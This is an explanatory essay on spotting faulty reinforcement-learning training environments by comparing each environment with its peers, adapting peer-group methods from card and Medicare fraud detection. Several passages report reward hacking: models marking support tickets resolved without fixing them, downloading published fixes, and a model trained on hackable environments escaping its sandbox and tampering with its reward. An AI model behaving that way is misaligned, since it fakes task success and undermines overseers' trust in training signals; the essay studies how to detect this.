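# Comparing reinforcement learning environments with their peers: outlier methods borrowed from fraud detection

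## Training environments and the reason for comparing them

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each attempt a language model makes at a task, and training strengthens the behaviour that passes. Developers first used this method at scale on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and have since extended it to office work, finance and science. A training run may draw tasks from hundreds or thousands of separately built packages, called environments, many of them bought from outside suppliers. An environment with a faulty check reinforces bad behaviour, and nobody has time to read every environment closely. Comparing each one with others of its kind is a quick way to decide which to read first.

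### One round of training

A round begins with a task, such as a code repository that contains a bug and an instruction to fix it. The model makes several independent attempts, called rollouts. A rollout can be anything from one written answer to a session of several hours in which the model opens files, runs commands and edits code. When a rollout ends, an automatic verifier checks whether the result earns the reward. For a bug repair, the verifier usually runs the project's tests. For a mathematics problem, it compares the final answer with an answer key. For a slide deck, it may be a second language model that grades the work against a list of criteria. The simplest reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the steps in the rewarded rollouts more likely, and the next round starts from the updated model.

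Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe the arithmetic of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. Suppose $G$ rollouts of the same task get rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, with average $\bar{r}$ and standard deviation $s$. Rollout $i$ then gets the "advantage"

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the rollout's steps more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each passing rollout gets about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If all 16 pass, or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the task teaches nothing.

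The formula includes the verifier's reward but not whether the answer was right. As Gupta and Joshi point out, GRPO therefore amplifies any answer the verifier accepts, including wrong ones.

### Environments and their suppliers

An environment is a set of tasks with the tools, files and verifier that a model needs to attempt them and earn a reward. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. They note that some people use the word for a single software container with one task, and others for a collection of many. In one of their examples, the model must build a pivot table from raw data in a clone of Excel, and the verifier compares the result with a reference solution. Some environments are far more elaborate. Turing, a supplier, invented a pillow manufacturer called Cirrus Sleep, with financial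 records, internal emails and performance reviews, according to WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation*, which summarises an article in The Atlantic.

Environments also differ greatly in size. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 147 environments with 2.2 million tasks in total. The 22 environments in science and education had about 1.86 million of those tasks, while the four in industry and infrastructure had 199.

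A task family is a declared category of environments, such as repository bug repair. An environment's pass rate is the share of its rollouts that the verifier rewards, for a stated version of the model. The version matters because the pass rate will be different after another week of training.

Barber and Denain describe three kinds of environment builder: specialised startups, older data companies such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing that used to sell mainly human-labelled data, and the AI labs' own teams. Their interviewees put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000, and contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. A simple website replica costs around $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product like Slack can cost about $300,000. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had discussed spending more than $1 billion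 on environments over the following year. One supplier, Mechanize, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, so a bad $200 task can waste computing worth many times its price.

The market is young and moves quickly. Mercor agreed to buy the environment builder Deeptune in July 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Inc. Russia reports that the chief executive of Halluminate, a finance specialist with nine staff, claims four of the five large American closed-model labs as paying clients and annualised revenue above $50 million. Suppliers also resell their products, and ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* says they have every reason to do so because each copy after the first costs almost nothing to deliver. Exclusive rights cost roughly four to five times as much, according to Barber and Denain. Reselling means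 that one supplier's mistake can end up in several companies' models.

### What goes wrong in them

Buyers worry most about reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. One researcher told Barber and Denain that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked." Their interviewees also want tasks of the right difficulty because, under the formula, a pass rate of 0% or 100% gives the model nothing to learn from. Several asked for a minimum pass rate of 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A pass rate of exactly zero is also suspicious because the task may be impossible.

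In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, describes several faults in training environments. A customer-support environment rewards the model for changing a ticket's status to "resolved", so the model learns to do that without solving the customer's problem. A mock sales database returns data that is minutes out of date. The model acts sensibly on that data but is penalized, so it learns to avoid the correct workflow. Files left over from one episode can also carry into the next, so that the model gains or loses reward for something it didn't do in that episode. Her rule of thumb is that when more than 5% of episodes fail because of the environment, the environment needs fixing before anyone attributes the failures to the model. She offers these faults as illustrations and gives no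 counts for them.

Two developers have published counts of faults in their environments, and the faults are common enough that nobody should assume a given environment's neighbours are clean. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix during a month-long freeze in spring 2026, for problems that ranged from reward hacking to broken tasks and misconfiguration. The company had been building environments faster than it could vet them, and its human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated flags as false alarms. Zarov and colleagues merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during their run, and found that 60 environments returned some form of the reference answer to the model.

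The consequences go beyond wasted computing. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments it knew were hackable. In simulated tests, that model broke out of its sandbox, attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own reward function. Versions without this training did nothing as severe.

A verifier can reward a wrong answer (a false accept) or fail to reward a right one (a false reject). Most of the research literature calls these false positives and false negatives. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured false accepts in data that had already been used to train a coding model. He ran 873 rewarded patches alongside the correct fixes, and a language model that reviewed the differences judged 60 of the patches (6.9%) to be wrong. One of these patches skipped the exact position in a nested data structure that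 the test examined. Other model reviews put the rate between 6.4% and 10.5%, and no person labelled any of the cases. For false rejects, Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, which found that at least 59.4% of the tasks reject correct solutions.

A verifier's most common type of error depends on what it checks and who wrote it. Rule-based answer checkers tend to reject correct answers, while test suites and language-model judges tend to accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected mathematics responses in which 38.5% were correct, often just written in an unexpected notation. Random errors in either direction mostly slow learning down, but false accepts that the model can learn to trigger are much worse. In a controlled experiment that the survey describes, a verifier wrongly rewarded responses containing the trigger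 "python", and true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier.

A faulty environment is one whose verifier or setup rewards wrong behaviour or withholds reward from right behaviour. A poisoned environment is one that someone made faulty on purpose. Comparison with peers can flag a fault but can't show whether it was deliberate. For example, Zarov and colleagues found widely used open environments in which the repository's version history still contained the official fix, and nothing in their account suggests more than carelessness. A saboteur could leave the same history in place deliberately, and the model would find the fix and pass just as often. Establishing intent requires other evidence, such as who changed the file and when.

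### Why one limit on the pass rate fails

A fixed screening limit, such as inspecting anything above 60%, may not suit every environment, because 60% may be normal for short arithmetic but alarming for repairs that span many files.

Working as a single agent, the model trained by Zarov and colleagues scored 92.2% on AIME 2026, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 27.5% on the hard portion of SWE-Bench Pro V2, which consists of repository repairs. For this model, 60% would be strangely low on the first and more than double the expected score on the second. These are benchmarks rather than training environments, but training environments differ in the same way. A single ceiling on scores would therefore either send reviewers many healthy mathematics environments or miss a leaking repair environment.

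A leak can hide at a much lower level than 60%. In one of their audits, 24 of 66 sessions in a repair environment downloaded the published fix or its repository from GitHub. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58 and the others 0.05. Pooled, that is an average of about 0.24, which no sane fixed limit would catch. Next to repair environments where the same model scores around 0.05, it would stand out at once. (The sessions that downloaded the fix may have had easier tasks, so the gap need not be all cheating.)

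The difficulty is partly algebraic. Let $p$ be the share of rollouts that truly solve their task, $a$ the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers and $b$ the rate at which it rejects right ones. Then

$$\text{pass rate} = p(1-b) + (1-p)\,a$$

A 60% pass rate could come from a model that solves 60% of the tasks and a perfect verifier. It could equally come from a model that solves only 20% and a verifier that accepts half of all wrong answers, or from a model that solves 80% and a verifier that rejects a quarter of the right ones. The pass rate is one observed number that depends on three unknowns: the true solve rate $p$ and the verifier's two error rates. Peer environments help because they supply a rough expectation for $p$. If the same model solves about 20% of similar tasks elsewhere, the second explanation is worth checking.

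Fixed limits also become outdated as the model learns. Barber and Denain's interviewees expect tasks that start at 0% to become learnable after some training, and may discard a task once it reaches about 70%. A limit that suited the model in the first week would need resetting every few weeks, separately for every family. Comparing environments with their peers on the same version of the model avoids these resets because the baseline changes with the model.

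### Unusual for environments of this kind

Peer comparison replaces the fixed limit with a test of whether an environment is unusual for its kind. The idea comes from fraud detection, where analysts compare a card account with accounts that normally behave like it. An environment's peer group is the set of environments it is compared with. This group may be smaller than the task family if the family mixes one-line fixes with week-long rewrites, or larger if the family has only three members. Much of the data already exists, since some developers log rewards by environment. Zarov and colleagues, for example, used the mean reward of each environment at each step to decide which environments to sample next.

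An unusually high pass rate suggests false accepts. So does an unusually fast rise, which would be expected when a model stumbles on a trick and training reinforces it. An unusually low or flat pass rate suggests false rejects or a broken setup, such as a missing file or a test that no correct answer can pass. Environments with low pass rates can be harmful as well as wasteful. Anthropic found that environments open to cheating, and environments that nobody can solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

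Learning speed, the rise in the log odds of passing over a stated amount of training, is worth comparing alongside the pass rate because verifier errors can cancel out in the latter. If the model solves half the tasks and the verifier rejects 20% of correct solutions and accepts 20% of incorrect ones, the measured pass rate is still exactly 50%. But when such errors are random, they multiply the learning signal by roughly $1 - a - b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two error rates. Here the factor is 0.6, so slow learning may be a sign of verifier errors even when the pass rate looks normal.

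An outlier can of course be innocent. Its tasks may just be easier than its peers', or better written. So the output is a suspicion score, a number that ranks environments for review and is not a verdict on any of them. How well the ranking works on real training environments is still largely a matter of inference, because no published study appears to have tested the whole procedure. Its steps are these:

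1. Measure the pass rate and learning speed of every environment at the same versions of the model.
2. Choose a peer group for each environment.
3. Adjust for differences that remain among the peers, such as the length of the tasks.
4. Compute how far each environment lies from its peers' median, on a scale that a few extreme members cannot distort.
5. Combine the measures into one suspicion score and rank the environments by it.
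6. Review the highest-ranked environments by reading rollouts and testing the verifier, then keep, repair or remove each one.

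## Peer-group analysis in card and insurance fraud

Statisticians developed peer comparison for bank cards in the early 2000s, and researchers have since applied it to hospital bills. Bolton and Hand (2002), in *Statistical Fraud Detection*, write that analysts usually detect fraud by comparing what they observe with what they expect. The expectation can come from the account's own past or from similar accounts.

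Neither comparison needs labelled examples of fraud, unlike methods that learn from past cases. Bolton and Hand point out that those methods can only find types of fraud that have occurred before. A developer who has just bought a batch of environments has no labels for them, so methods that work without labels are the natural ones to borrow.

### An account's peers and its own past

Bolton and Hand presented peer-group analysis and break-point analysis at a credit-scoring conference in Edinburgh in 2001. Peer-group analysis compares an account with others that behaved like it in an earlier period, while break-point analysis compares an account's latest spending with its own earlier spending. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Mining-based Fraud Detection Research* (Phua, Lee and colleagues, 2010) reports that Bolton and Hand recommended a t-statistic for both. For peer-group analysis, the t-statistic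 is the distance between the account and the centre of its peer group, divided by a measure of spread.

Hand (2007) explains in *Mining personal banking data to detect fraud* that people spend unusually just before Christmas, so a model of each customer's own habits may flag honest purchases. Suppose a customer spends an average of £100 a week, with a standard deviation of £25, and spends £250 in the week before Christmas. That is six standard deviations above the customer's own average. If similar customers spend an average of £240 that week, with a standard deviation of £40, the customer is only a quarter of a standard deviation above their average.

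Peer comparison can also catch an account that fails to change. Break-point analysis would not flag a customer who still spends £100 that week, even though this is 3.5 standard deviations below the peers. Peer comparison is probably just as useful for training environments, where it could catch a broken environment whose pass rate stays flat while similar ones climb. Comparing each environment only with its own past would miss this, and could also flag a large share of environments after any good week, because a model in training tends to improve at many tasks at once.

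Break-point analysis does keep one advantage, which is that it works for an account that resembles no other.

### How the card procedure works

In *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis*, Weston, Adams and colleagues (2007) turned the idea into a procedure for real card data. The team, which included Hand, worked with four banks.

An account is an irregular stream of transactions, so the team first summarised each one over a window of several days. They used three numbers: the mean amount spent, the number of transactions and the entropy of the merchant types. Entropy measures how evenly the transactions are spread over 16 groups of merchants plus cash machines. A card that its owner uses only for petrol has an entropy of zero. If the owner splits the transactions equally between petrol and groceries, the entropy is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. (Some people really do keep one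 card for petrol, as Bolton and Hand mention.)

The windows also align the accounts in time. Two customers rarely shop at the same moment, but both have three summary numbers for the week ending on Tuesday night. The team recalculated these numbers every midnight. A shorter window makes them more sensitive to each new transaction, which helps catch a thief early but presumably also makes honest accounts look more erratic.

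To find an account's peers, Weston and colleagues divided its earlier history into equal, non-overlapping windows. With eight windows and three numbers in each, every account became a point in 24-dimensional space. They then "whitened" each window, transforming the three numbers so that they had equal spread across all the accounts and no correlation with one another. Without this step, a number that varies widely, such as the amount spent, would dominate the comparison. An account's peers are its $k$ nearest neighbours in this space. The search also considered how often people used their cards, because accounts with few transactions are unlikely to track busy ones.

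The procedure did not test an account on days without transactions, so it could not flag a long silence as suspicious. It drew the peers from the closest accounts that had been active at least once in the current window.

The last step uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far the account now lies from its peers. This is the distance from the peers' average, scaled by the peers' spread and adjusted for correlations between the variables. For example, suppose that peers who make more purchases also visit more kinds of shop. An account that does more of both is then fairly ordinary, but one that makes many more purchases, all at one kind of shop, is much further out, even if neither number is extreme on its own. The method flags the account if its distance exceeds a threshold chosen by the analyst.

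Analysts don't always have to infer peer groups from behaviour. Weston and colleagues note that an employer looking for staff fraud can group people by job description, and that an IBM system for health care fraud grouped providers by geography and specialty. An environment's declared task family is also a grouping known in advance, and it is only as good as its labels.

### Contaminated peer groups

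A peer group may contain undetected fraud. One or two defrauded accounts can widen the group's spread enough that a real fraud looks ordinary (masking). They can also pull the average towards themselves and make an honest account look unusual (swamping).

Weston and colleagues did not want an account that had strayed far from its own peer group on a given day to help define normal behaviour for other accounts that day. So for each peer group they kept only the 75% of members that were closest to their own peer groups. The exclusion applies only to that day, so an account can count as a peer again once its behaviour returns to normal. Bolton and Hand mention a related suggestion by Cahill and colleagues, who worked on telephone fraud, to leave out very suspicious calls when updating a customer's profile.

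The rule should work well when the bad accounts are few and unlike one another. It works less well when many of them share the same fault, because each is then close to its own peers and the rule does not remove it. This could realistically happen with training environments. If the answer-leaking environments that Zarov and colleagues found were concentrated in one task family, they could make up most of a peer group. Discarding a quarter of the group would then not help, and might even remove the clean environments instead.

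### Accounts with no usable peers

The nearest neighbours of an unusual account can still be far away. Weston and colleagues therefore measured the quality of each peer group. Let $y_t$ be the three whitened numbers for the target account at time $t$, and $x_{i,t}$ those of its $i$-th peer. Then

$$q_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(y_t - x_{i,t})^{\top}(y_t - x_{i,t}), \qquad Q = \frac{1}{t_e - t_s}\sum_{t=t_s}^{t_e} q_t$$

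The quantity $q_t$ is the average squared distance between the account and its peers at one time, and $Q$ averages it over a period from $t_s$ to $t_e$. The divisor in $Q$ is one less than the number of terms, which makes no difference when ranking accounts over the same period. A small $Q$ means that the peers have followed the account closely. With two peers at distances of 0.3 and 0.5, $q_t$ is 0.17, and at distances of 1 and 2, it is 2.5.

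A little algebra separates two reasons for a poor score. If $\bar{x}_t$ is the average of the peers, then

$$q_t = \lVert y_t - \bar{x}_t\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert x_{i,t} - \bar{x}_t\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the account is far from its peers, and the second is large when the peers are far from each other. Scattered peers are a weak standard for comparison, but an account far from a tight group of peers may be what the analyst is looking for.

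The card team could largely avoid this confusion because they selected accounts with a fraud-free history and could judge peer quality on that history. But an environment may have been faulty from its first rollout, in which case it never tracked its healthy peers, so a developer who exempted every environment with a high $Q$ could exempt the worst ones. Sending such environments for separate review seems safer than treating them as cleared.

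In an abstract for the Royal Statistical Society's 2007 meeting *Plastic Card Fraud Detection*, Weston wrote that a peer group is unlikely to track an account indefinitely. People change jobs and move house. Environments can also stop tracking each other, for example when a model has mastered the easy tasks in one but still has many to learn in the other.

### What the card experiment found

Weston and colleagues tested the procedure on about 4,000 accounts over four months. Every account had more than 80 transactions and no fraud in the first three months, and about 6% were defrauded in the fourth. Hand reports 4,159 accounts, 241 of them defrauded, for what appears to be the same experiment. The team built the peer groups from the first three months, then ran the detector once a day through the last month with 100 active peers per account. They tried summary windows of 1 to 14 days and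 used 7 days as the standard.

To judge the results by an investigator's workload, they plotted the share of frauds missed against the share of accounts flagged each day, then averaged the curves over the month. Random flagging produces a straight diagonal line, while a perfect detector would find all the frauds with very few flags.

To test whether peer groups do more than find accounts with extreme spending, the team ran the detector again with the largest possible peer group, which is every account except the target. They compared this whole-population detector with the ordinary peer groups and with peer groups cleaned by the 75% rule. They concluded that peer-group analysis finds "frauds that are not global outliers to the population," meaning that some defrauded accounts looked normal among all customers but unusual among customers who had previously behaved like them.

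That is the main result relevant to environments, but it is modest. The team reported the comparison as curves, with no single summary figure. They plotted the difference between the detectors on an axis from only −0.1 to 0.1, which suggests that neither was far ahead. They also concluded that some accounts evolve closely enough for the method to work, but said that it may not work on all accounts.

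The selection of accounts also made the method look somewhat better. Each account had more than 80 transactions in four months, or over 20 a month, so the test excluded rarely used cards. Bolton and Hand quote an estimate that 4 in 10,000 active accounts are fraudulent in a month, and the rate in the experiment was over a hundred times that. This high rate makes the experiment a better model for training environments than for banking, since faulty environments are far more common than defrauded cards.

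Few other public tests exist to check the result against. Bolton and Hand explain that detailed descriptions of detection methods help criminals, so banks withhold their data and researchers often publish censored results.

### Hospitals compared with similar hospitals

A larger test, in health insurance, used a different way of choosing peers. In *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Explainable Health Care Fraud Detection*, Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu (2022) studied 7,661 US hospitals and other inpatient providers using 11.2 million 2017 claims to Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people. Medicare pays a fixed amount for each hospital stay according to its billing code, whatever the treatment costs. A hospital can therefore earn more by giving a patient a code for a more severe condition, which is called upcoding.

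Shekhar and colleagues did not use these billing codes to choose peers, because a dishonest hospital can manipulate them. They used two descriptions that are harder to distort. One was the share of stays in each broad category of medicine, such as circulatory or digestive disease. The other was the mix of chronic conditions among the patients. Each description is a set of shares, and the distance between hospitals $j$ and $k$ is the Hellinger distance

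$$d_{jk} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\lVert\sqrt{v_j} - \sqrt{v_k}\rVert$$

where $v_j$ and $v_k$ are the two sets of shares and the square root applies to each share separately. Two hospitals are peers if their similarity, $1 - d_{jk}$, is at least 0.8. For a simple example, take a hospital whose stays are half circulatory and half digestive. Another with a 70/30 split has a similarity of 0.85 to it and counts as a peer. One with an 80/20 split has a similarity of 0.77 and does not.

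The size of the peer group therefore varies. Shekhar and colleagues argue that a fixed size would force distant hospitals into some groups and distort the standard. The card procedure always found the required number of neighbours, so it needed the quality measure to identify poor matches. With a threshold, however, an unusual hospital may have hardly any peers. The study excluded hospitals with fewer than five, so the most unusual hospitals were never checked this way.

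The next step turns a difference in coding into money. The peers' codes are averaged with more weight for hospitals that are more similar and have more claims. If $v_{j,c}$ is the share of hospital $j$'s claims with billing code $c$, and $q_{j,c}$ is the weighted share among its peers, then

$$\text{excess spending}_j = \sum_c \text{cost}(c)\,(v_{j,c} - q_{j,c})$$

Suppose there are only two codes, worth $6,000 and $10,000. If the peers use the expensive code for 20% of stays and the hospital uses it for 35%, the excess is 15% of $4,000, or $600 per claim. An investigator can see which code produces the excess and read the claims that use it.

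### How much the peer comparison contributed

Shekhar and colleagues collected thousands of US Justice Department press releases that mentioned Medicare and checked which hospitals the releases named. About 1 in 20 hospitals appeared overall, compared with 21 of the 50 that the researchers ranked as most suspicious, roughly eight times the overall rate.

But that ranking combined the peer comparison with two other detectors. One used regression to find hospitals whose patients cost more than their medical history and location would predict, and the other searched for unusual combinations of diagnosis and procedure codes. On its own, the peer detector performed about as well as ranking hospitals by their average payment, which requires no peers. The detector of unusual code combinations did at least twice as well as simple rankings like that one.

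Shekhar and colleagues describe the peer result as a lower bound, because the Justice Department can't pursue every fraud and some highly ranked hospitals may be guilty but unprosecuted. This is a fair point about the absolute score, but the incomplete list of prosecuted hospitals also lowers the simple rankings' scores, so it doesn't explain why the peer detector failed to beat them. Their better argument is that investigators can learn from a peer comparison which billing codes to examine, whereas they learn very little from a high average payment.

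The researchers combined the detectors by instant-runoff voting. Each of the eight rankings counts as one vote for the hospital it lists as most suspicious. If no hospital has a majority, the usual procedure eliminates the one with the fewest votes and transfers those votes to the next choices. The winner goes first in the final list. The researchers then remove it from all eight rankings and repeat the vote for second place. Voting avoids converting dollars and other kinds of score to a common scale.

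Five of the eight rankings came from the detector of unusual codes, two from the peer comparison and one from the regression. When those five agreed on a hospital, they formed a majority regardless of the other three. The result of 21 out of 50 is therefore better treated as evidence for combining several views of the same hospital, including peer comparison, rather than for peer comparison alone.

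### Specialists and other innocent outliers

The Cleveland Clinic topped the combined list, ranking first for unusual codes, 17th in the peer comparison and 27th in the regression. Shekhar and colleagues state that their data provide no evidence of fraud by the Clinic, and that their explanations do not match the reasons for its two earlier settlements with the Justice Department. They note that the Clinic's two closest peers, New York Presbyterian and Beth Israel Deaconess, are similarly prestigious and also provide specialty care, in response to the objection that a famous specialist hospital treats unusually sick people.

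This answers only part of the objection. The peer groups are based on broad categories of medicine and chronic conditions, and two hospitals could match closely on both while one takes harder cases. The same could easily happen with environments. Two sets of repository repair tasks might use the same language and tools, while one has much clearer instructions and so a higher pass rate.

Park and Brociner (2026) work for Falcon Health, a company that builds systems for reviewing medical claims. In *Explainable Provider Behavior Profiles for Fraud, Waste, and Abuse Review*, they warn that when the peer definition is weak, peer comparison can confuse misconduct with specialisation, patient mix, geography or the selection of providers in an insurer's network. They also list innocent reasons for a sudden change in billing, including a new line of service, a replaced procedure code and incomplete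 records. Claims can show that a provider's behaviour changed but rarely show intent.

Their system measures a provider's distance from peers separately from the provider's own change over time. They had found that peer scores gave useful context but did not describe how a provider's behaviour had developed. The same separation would help with environments. An environment that has always had a high pass rate may just contain easy tasks, or may have leaked answers from the start. If the pass rate instead matched its peers for weeks and then rose sharply, it is worth checking what the model began to do that week.

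Park and Brociner also report that provider ranks on their review list had correlations of only 0.262 and 0.237 between adjacent quarters, although 82% and 91% of the earlier quarter's eligible providers remained eligible. Some reshuffling is unsurprising in a list of more than 400,000 providers, but correlations this low are a reason to give little weight to the difference between tenth and fortieth place on a single date. The paper mainly tests whether the profiles are stable and informative, and does not show that they find more fraud.

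### From accounts to environments

*Fault mining using peer group analysis* (Weston, Adams and colleagues, 2012) extended peer-group analysis from fraud to faults. It proposed monitoring large numbers of devices by comparing each one with others that had behaved similarly. This is an encouraging precedent, because a training environment with a carelessly written verifier is more like a faulty device than a fraudster. The table below extends the idea to environments. Its last column is inferred from the fraud studies and has not been tested on training data.

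| Card fraud | Insurance fraud | Training environments | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Hospital | Environment | All environments train one shared model, so their learning curves are not independent. |
| Transaction | Claim | Rollout | Customers choose when to spend, but the developer chooses how many rollouts each environment gets. |
| Merchant type | Category of medicine | Task type | Card data come with merchant types, while the developer may have to define task types. |
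| Group of similar customers | Specialty | Task family | A family may mix very easy and very hard tasks under one label. |
| Week of spending | Year of claims | Results at one version of the model | The model changes between versions, so results from different versions are not comparable. |
| Fraud-free months | No guaranteed clean period | Usually no clean period | An environment may be faulty from its first rollout. |

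The most serious difference from fraud detection is that the environments all train the same model. One customer's stolen card doesn't change how other customers shop, but a trick the model learns in one environment can change what it does in the others. If several peers have the same weakness, their pass rates may rise together, and the environment where the model learned the trick will no longer be an outlier. Anthropic's experiment with hackable environments shows that such habits can spread well beyond the tasks where the model learned them.

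Because the environments share a model, a hundred of them do not supply a hundred independent observations of normal learning. A change in the training settings or a newly learned skill can affect learning in many of them at once, so the usual probability attached to a t-statistic would overstate the evidence from a large deviation. However, comparison with peers removes shared movement that affects all of them about equally, as it removes the effect of Christmas in Hand's example.

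Weston and colleagues could choose peers by past spending because the fraud came later. Without such a clean period, a developer who groups environments by past pass rates will match one that has leaked its answers from the beginning with easy environments, and it will look normal among them. The hospital study is the better model because Shekhar and colleagues chose peers by characteristics that upcoding could not easily change. For an environment, these characteristics might include the programming language, the number of files to edit and the tools the model can use.

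## Measuring pass rate and learning speed

A developer could compute each environment's pass rate and learning speed from the rewards that training already logs. But those rewards come only from the tasks the training pipeline kept, run under the limits each supplier set. Either the task selection or the limits can distort a pass rate as much as a real fault in the environment can.

### The same conditions for every environment

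A fair measurement uses the same saved version of the model, the same sampling settings, the same number of attempts per task and the same budget of time and tool calls for every environment. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents 60,000 times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and pass rates varied widely with the setup. The model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks with one scaffold (the program that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands) and 34.9% with another. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token.

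Sampling at the temperature used in training is better than sampling at temperature 0, because it measures the behaviour that training rewards. Even at temperature 0, which ought to remove randomness, repeated runs of the same agent gave different scores. Miller (2024) warns in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that lowering the temperature can also shift the average score.

The pass rate used here counts every attempt separately. A supplier might instead count a task as passed if any of five attempts succeeds. With its training scaffold, DeepSWE-preview passed 34.4% of single attempts but solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts.

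Equal limits on computing resources can lower one environment's pass rate and leave another's unchanged. For example, a repair that compiles a large project may hit a memory limit that a one-line fix never approaches. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the same model scored 6 percentage points higher on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 with unlimited resources than with the strictest limits. Infrastructure errors, such as running out of memory, affected 5.8% of tasks under the strictest limits and 0.5% without limits. The makers of Terminal-Bench now run tasks with ample resources first, then choose limits that don't affect the scores. A developer could do the same, and record how many rollouts end because they hit a limit.

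The environment must also stay the same between measurements. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and scores rose by up to 12 points after the repairs (*Benchmarks as Software*). If a supplier ships a repair like that between two measurements, the higher score will look like learning. The developer then has to remeasure the earlier version of the model on the repaired environment.

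### How difficulty filtering distorts the training log

Practitioners routinely discard tasks that the model always passes or always fails, as *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) notes, because uniform results give GRPO nothing to learn from. Some filter tasks before training. *VeriGraph* (2026), for example, has the model attempt each task eight times and keeps tasks with a pass rate between 0.1 and 0.8. Others filter during training. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) keeps tasks whose current pass rate falls inside a band, such as 0.25 to 0.75, and draws more tasks until the batch is full.

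The limits differ between pipelines. *ReNCE* (2026) permanently removes tasks that the model passes more than 80% of the time. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering again between major stages of training to remove the easiest tasks. *DARE* (2026) keeps every task but draws the very easy and very hard ones less often. These methods may help training, but the average reward in the log is no longer the environment's pass rate.

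It is possible to calculate the size of the distortion for the mildest filter, which discards only groups of rollouts that all pass or all fail. If the model passes a task with probability $p$ and makes $G$ independent attempts, the average pass rate among the groups that survive is

$$\frac{p - p^G}{1 - p^G - (1-p)^G}$$

With eight attempts, a task that the model passes 2% of the time appears in the log at 13%, because every surviving group contains at least one success. A task at 10% appears at 18%, and one at 98% appears at 87%. The filter pulls logged pass rates towards 50%, which makes unusual environments harder to spot. It also understates learning. If the model improves from 2% to 10% on a task, the logged rate rises only from 13% to 18%.

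When the pass rate is close to 0% or 100%, this filter leaves almost nothing to log. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026) reports that in a visual Sudoku experiment, the filter discarded 99.7% of the groups on the hardest puzzles, all because every attempt in them failed. The filter would also discard groups in which a leak let the model pass every time, so the worst environments could be almost entirely missing from the log.

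Filtering also changes how much training each environment gets. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) point out that an environment's actual share of training is proportional to its planned share multiplied by the fraction of its groups with mixed results. If two environments each supply half the tasks, and 90% of the groups are mixed in one and 30% in the other, the actual split is 75 to 25. Raj and colleagues could not work out the actual shares in their own training run because their logs did not record which groups were discarded.

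### A fixed probe set

The remedy is to measure pass rates separately from training. Before any filtering, the developer randomly selects tasks from each environment as a probe set and never trains on them. At chosen points in training, the model attempts every probe task the same number of times, with the developer counting every attempt in the pass rate. The environment's own verifier scores the attempts, and the developer leaves its errors uncorrected because the comparison is meant to reveal them.

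Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) set a good example for this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They held out 1,000 random mathematics problems and had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 training steps. They trained on 768 rollouts per step, so these tests added about a fifth to the total number of rollouts. That is manageable for mathematics, but it could take a great deal of compute where one rollout takes hours, and a developer may have to test on fewer tasks there.

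Measuring every 100 steps may also be too infrequent. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that wrongly accepted near misses. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer, so nearly every rollout earned the reward. Measurements at steps 0 and 100 would show the jump but not when it happened, which matters to a reviewer deciding which rollouts to read. Measuring more often early in training seems worthwhile.

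Some environments have too few tasks to hold any out. The developer can then use the training tasks as the probe set, still without filtering them, but some of the measured rise may come from memorised answers.

The training log is still useful alongside the probe results. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) plots three curves: accuracy on held-out questions, average reward on the questions selected for training, and the fraction of groups with uniform rewards. If reward on the selected questions stays flat while held-out accuracy climbs, the filter may simply be replacing mastered tasks with harder ones.

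### Learning speed as a change in log odds

The table below introduces an invented example that later sections also use. It has twelve environments of bug-repair tasks. In six of them the model has to edit one file, and in the other six it has to edit several. Each environment has a probe set of 250 tasks, and the model attempts each task eight times at step 0 and eight times at step 200.

| Environment | Type of repair | Pass rate at step 0 | Pass rate at step 200 | Learning speed |
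|---|---|---|---|---|
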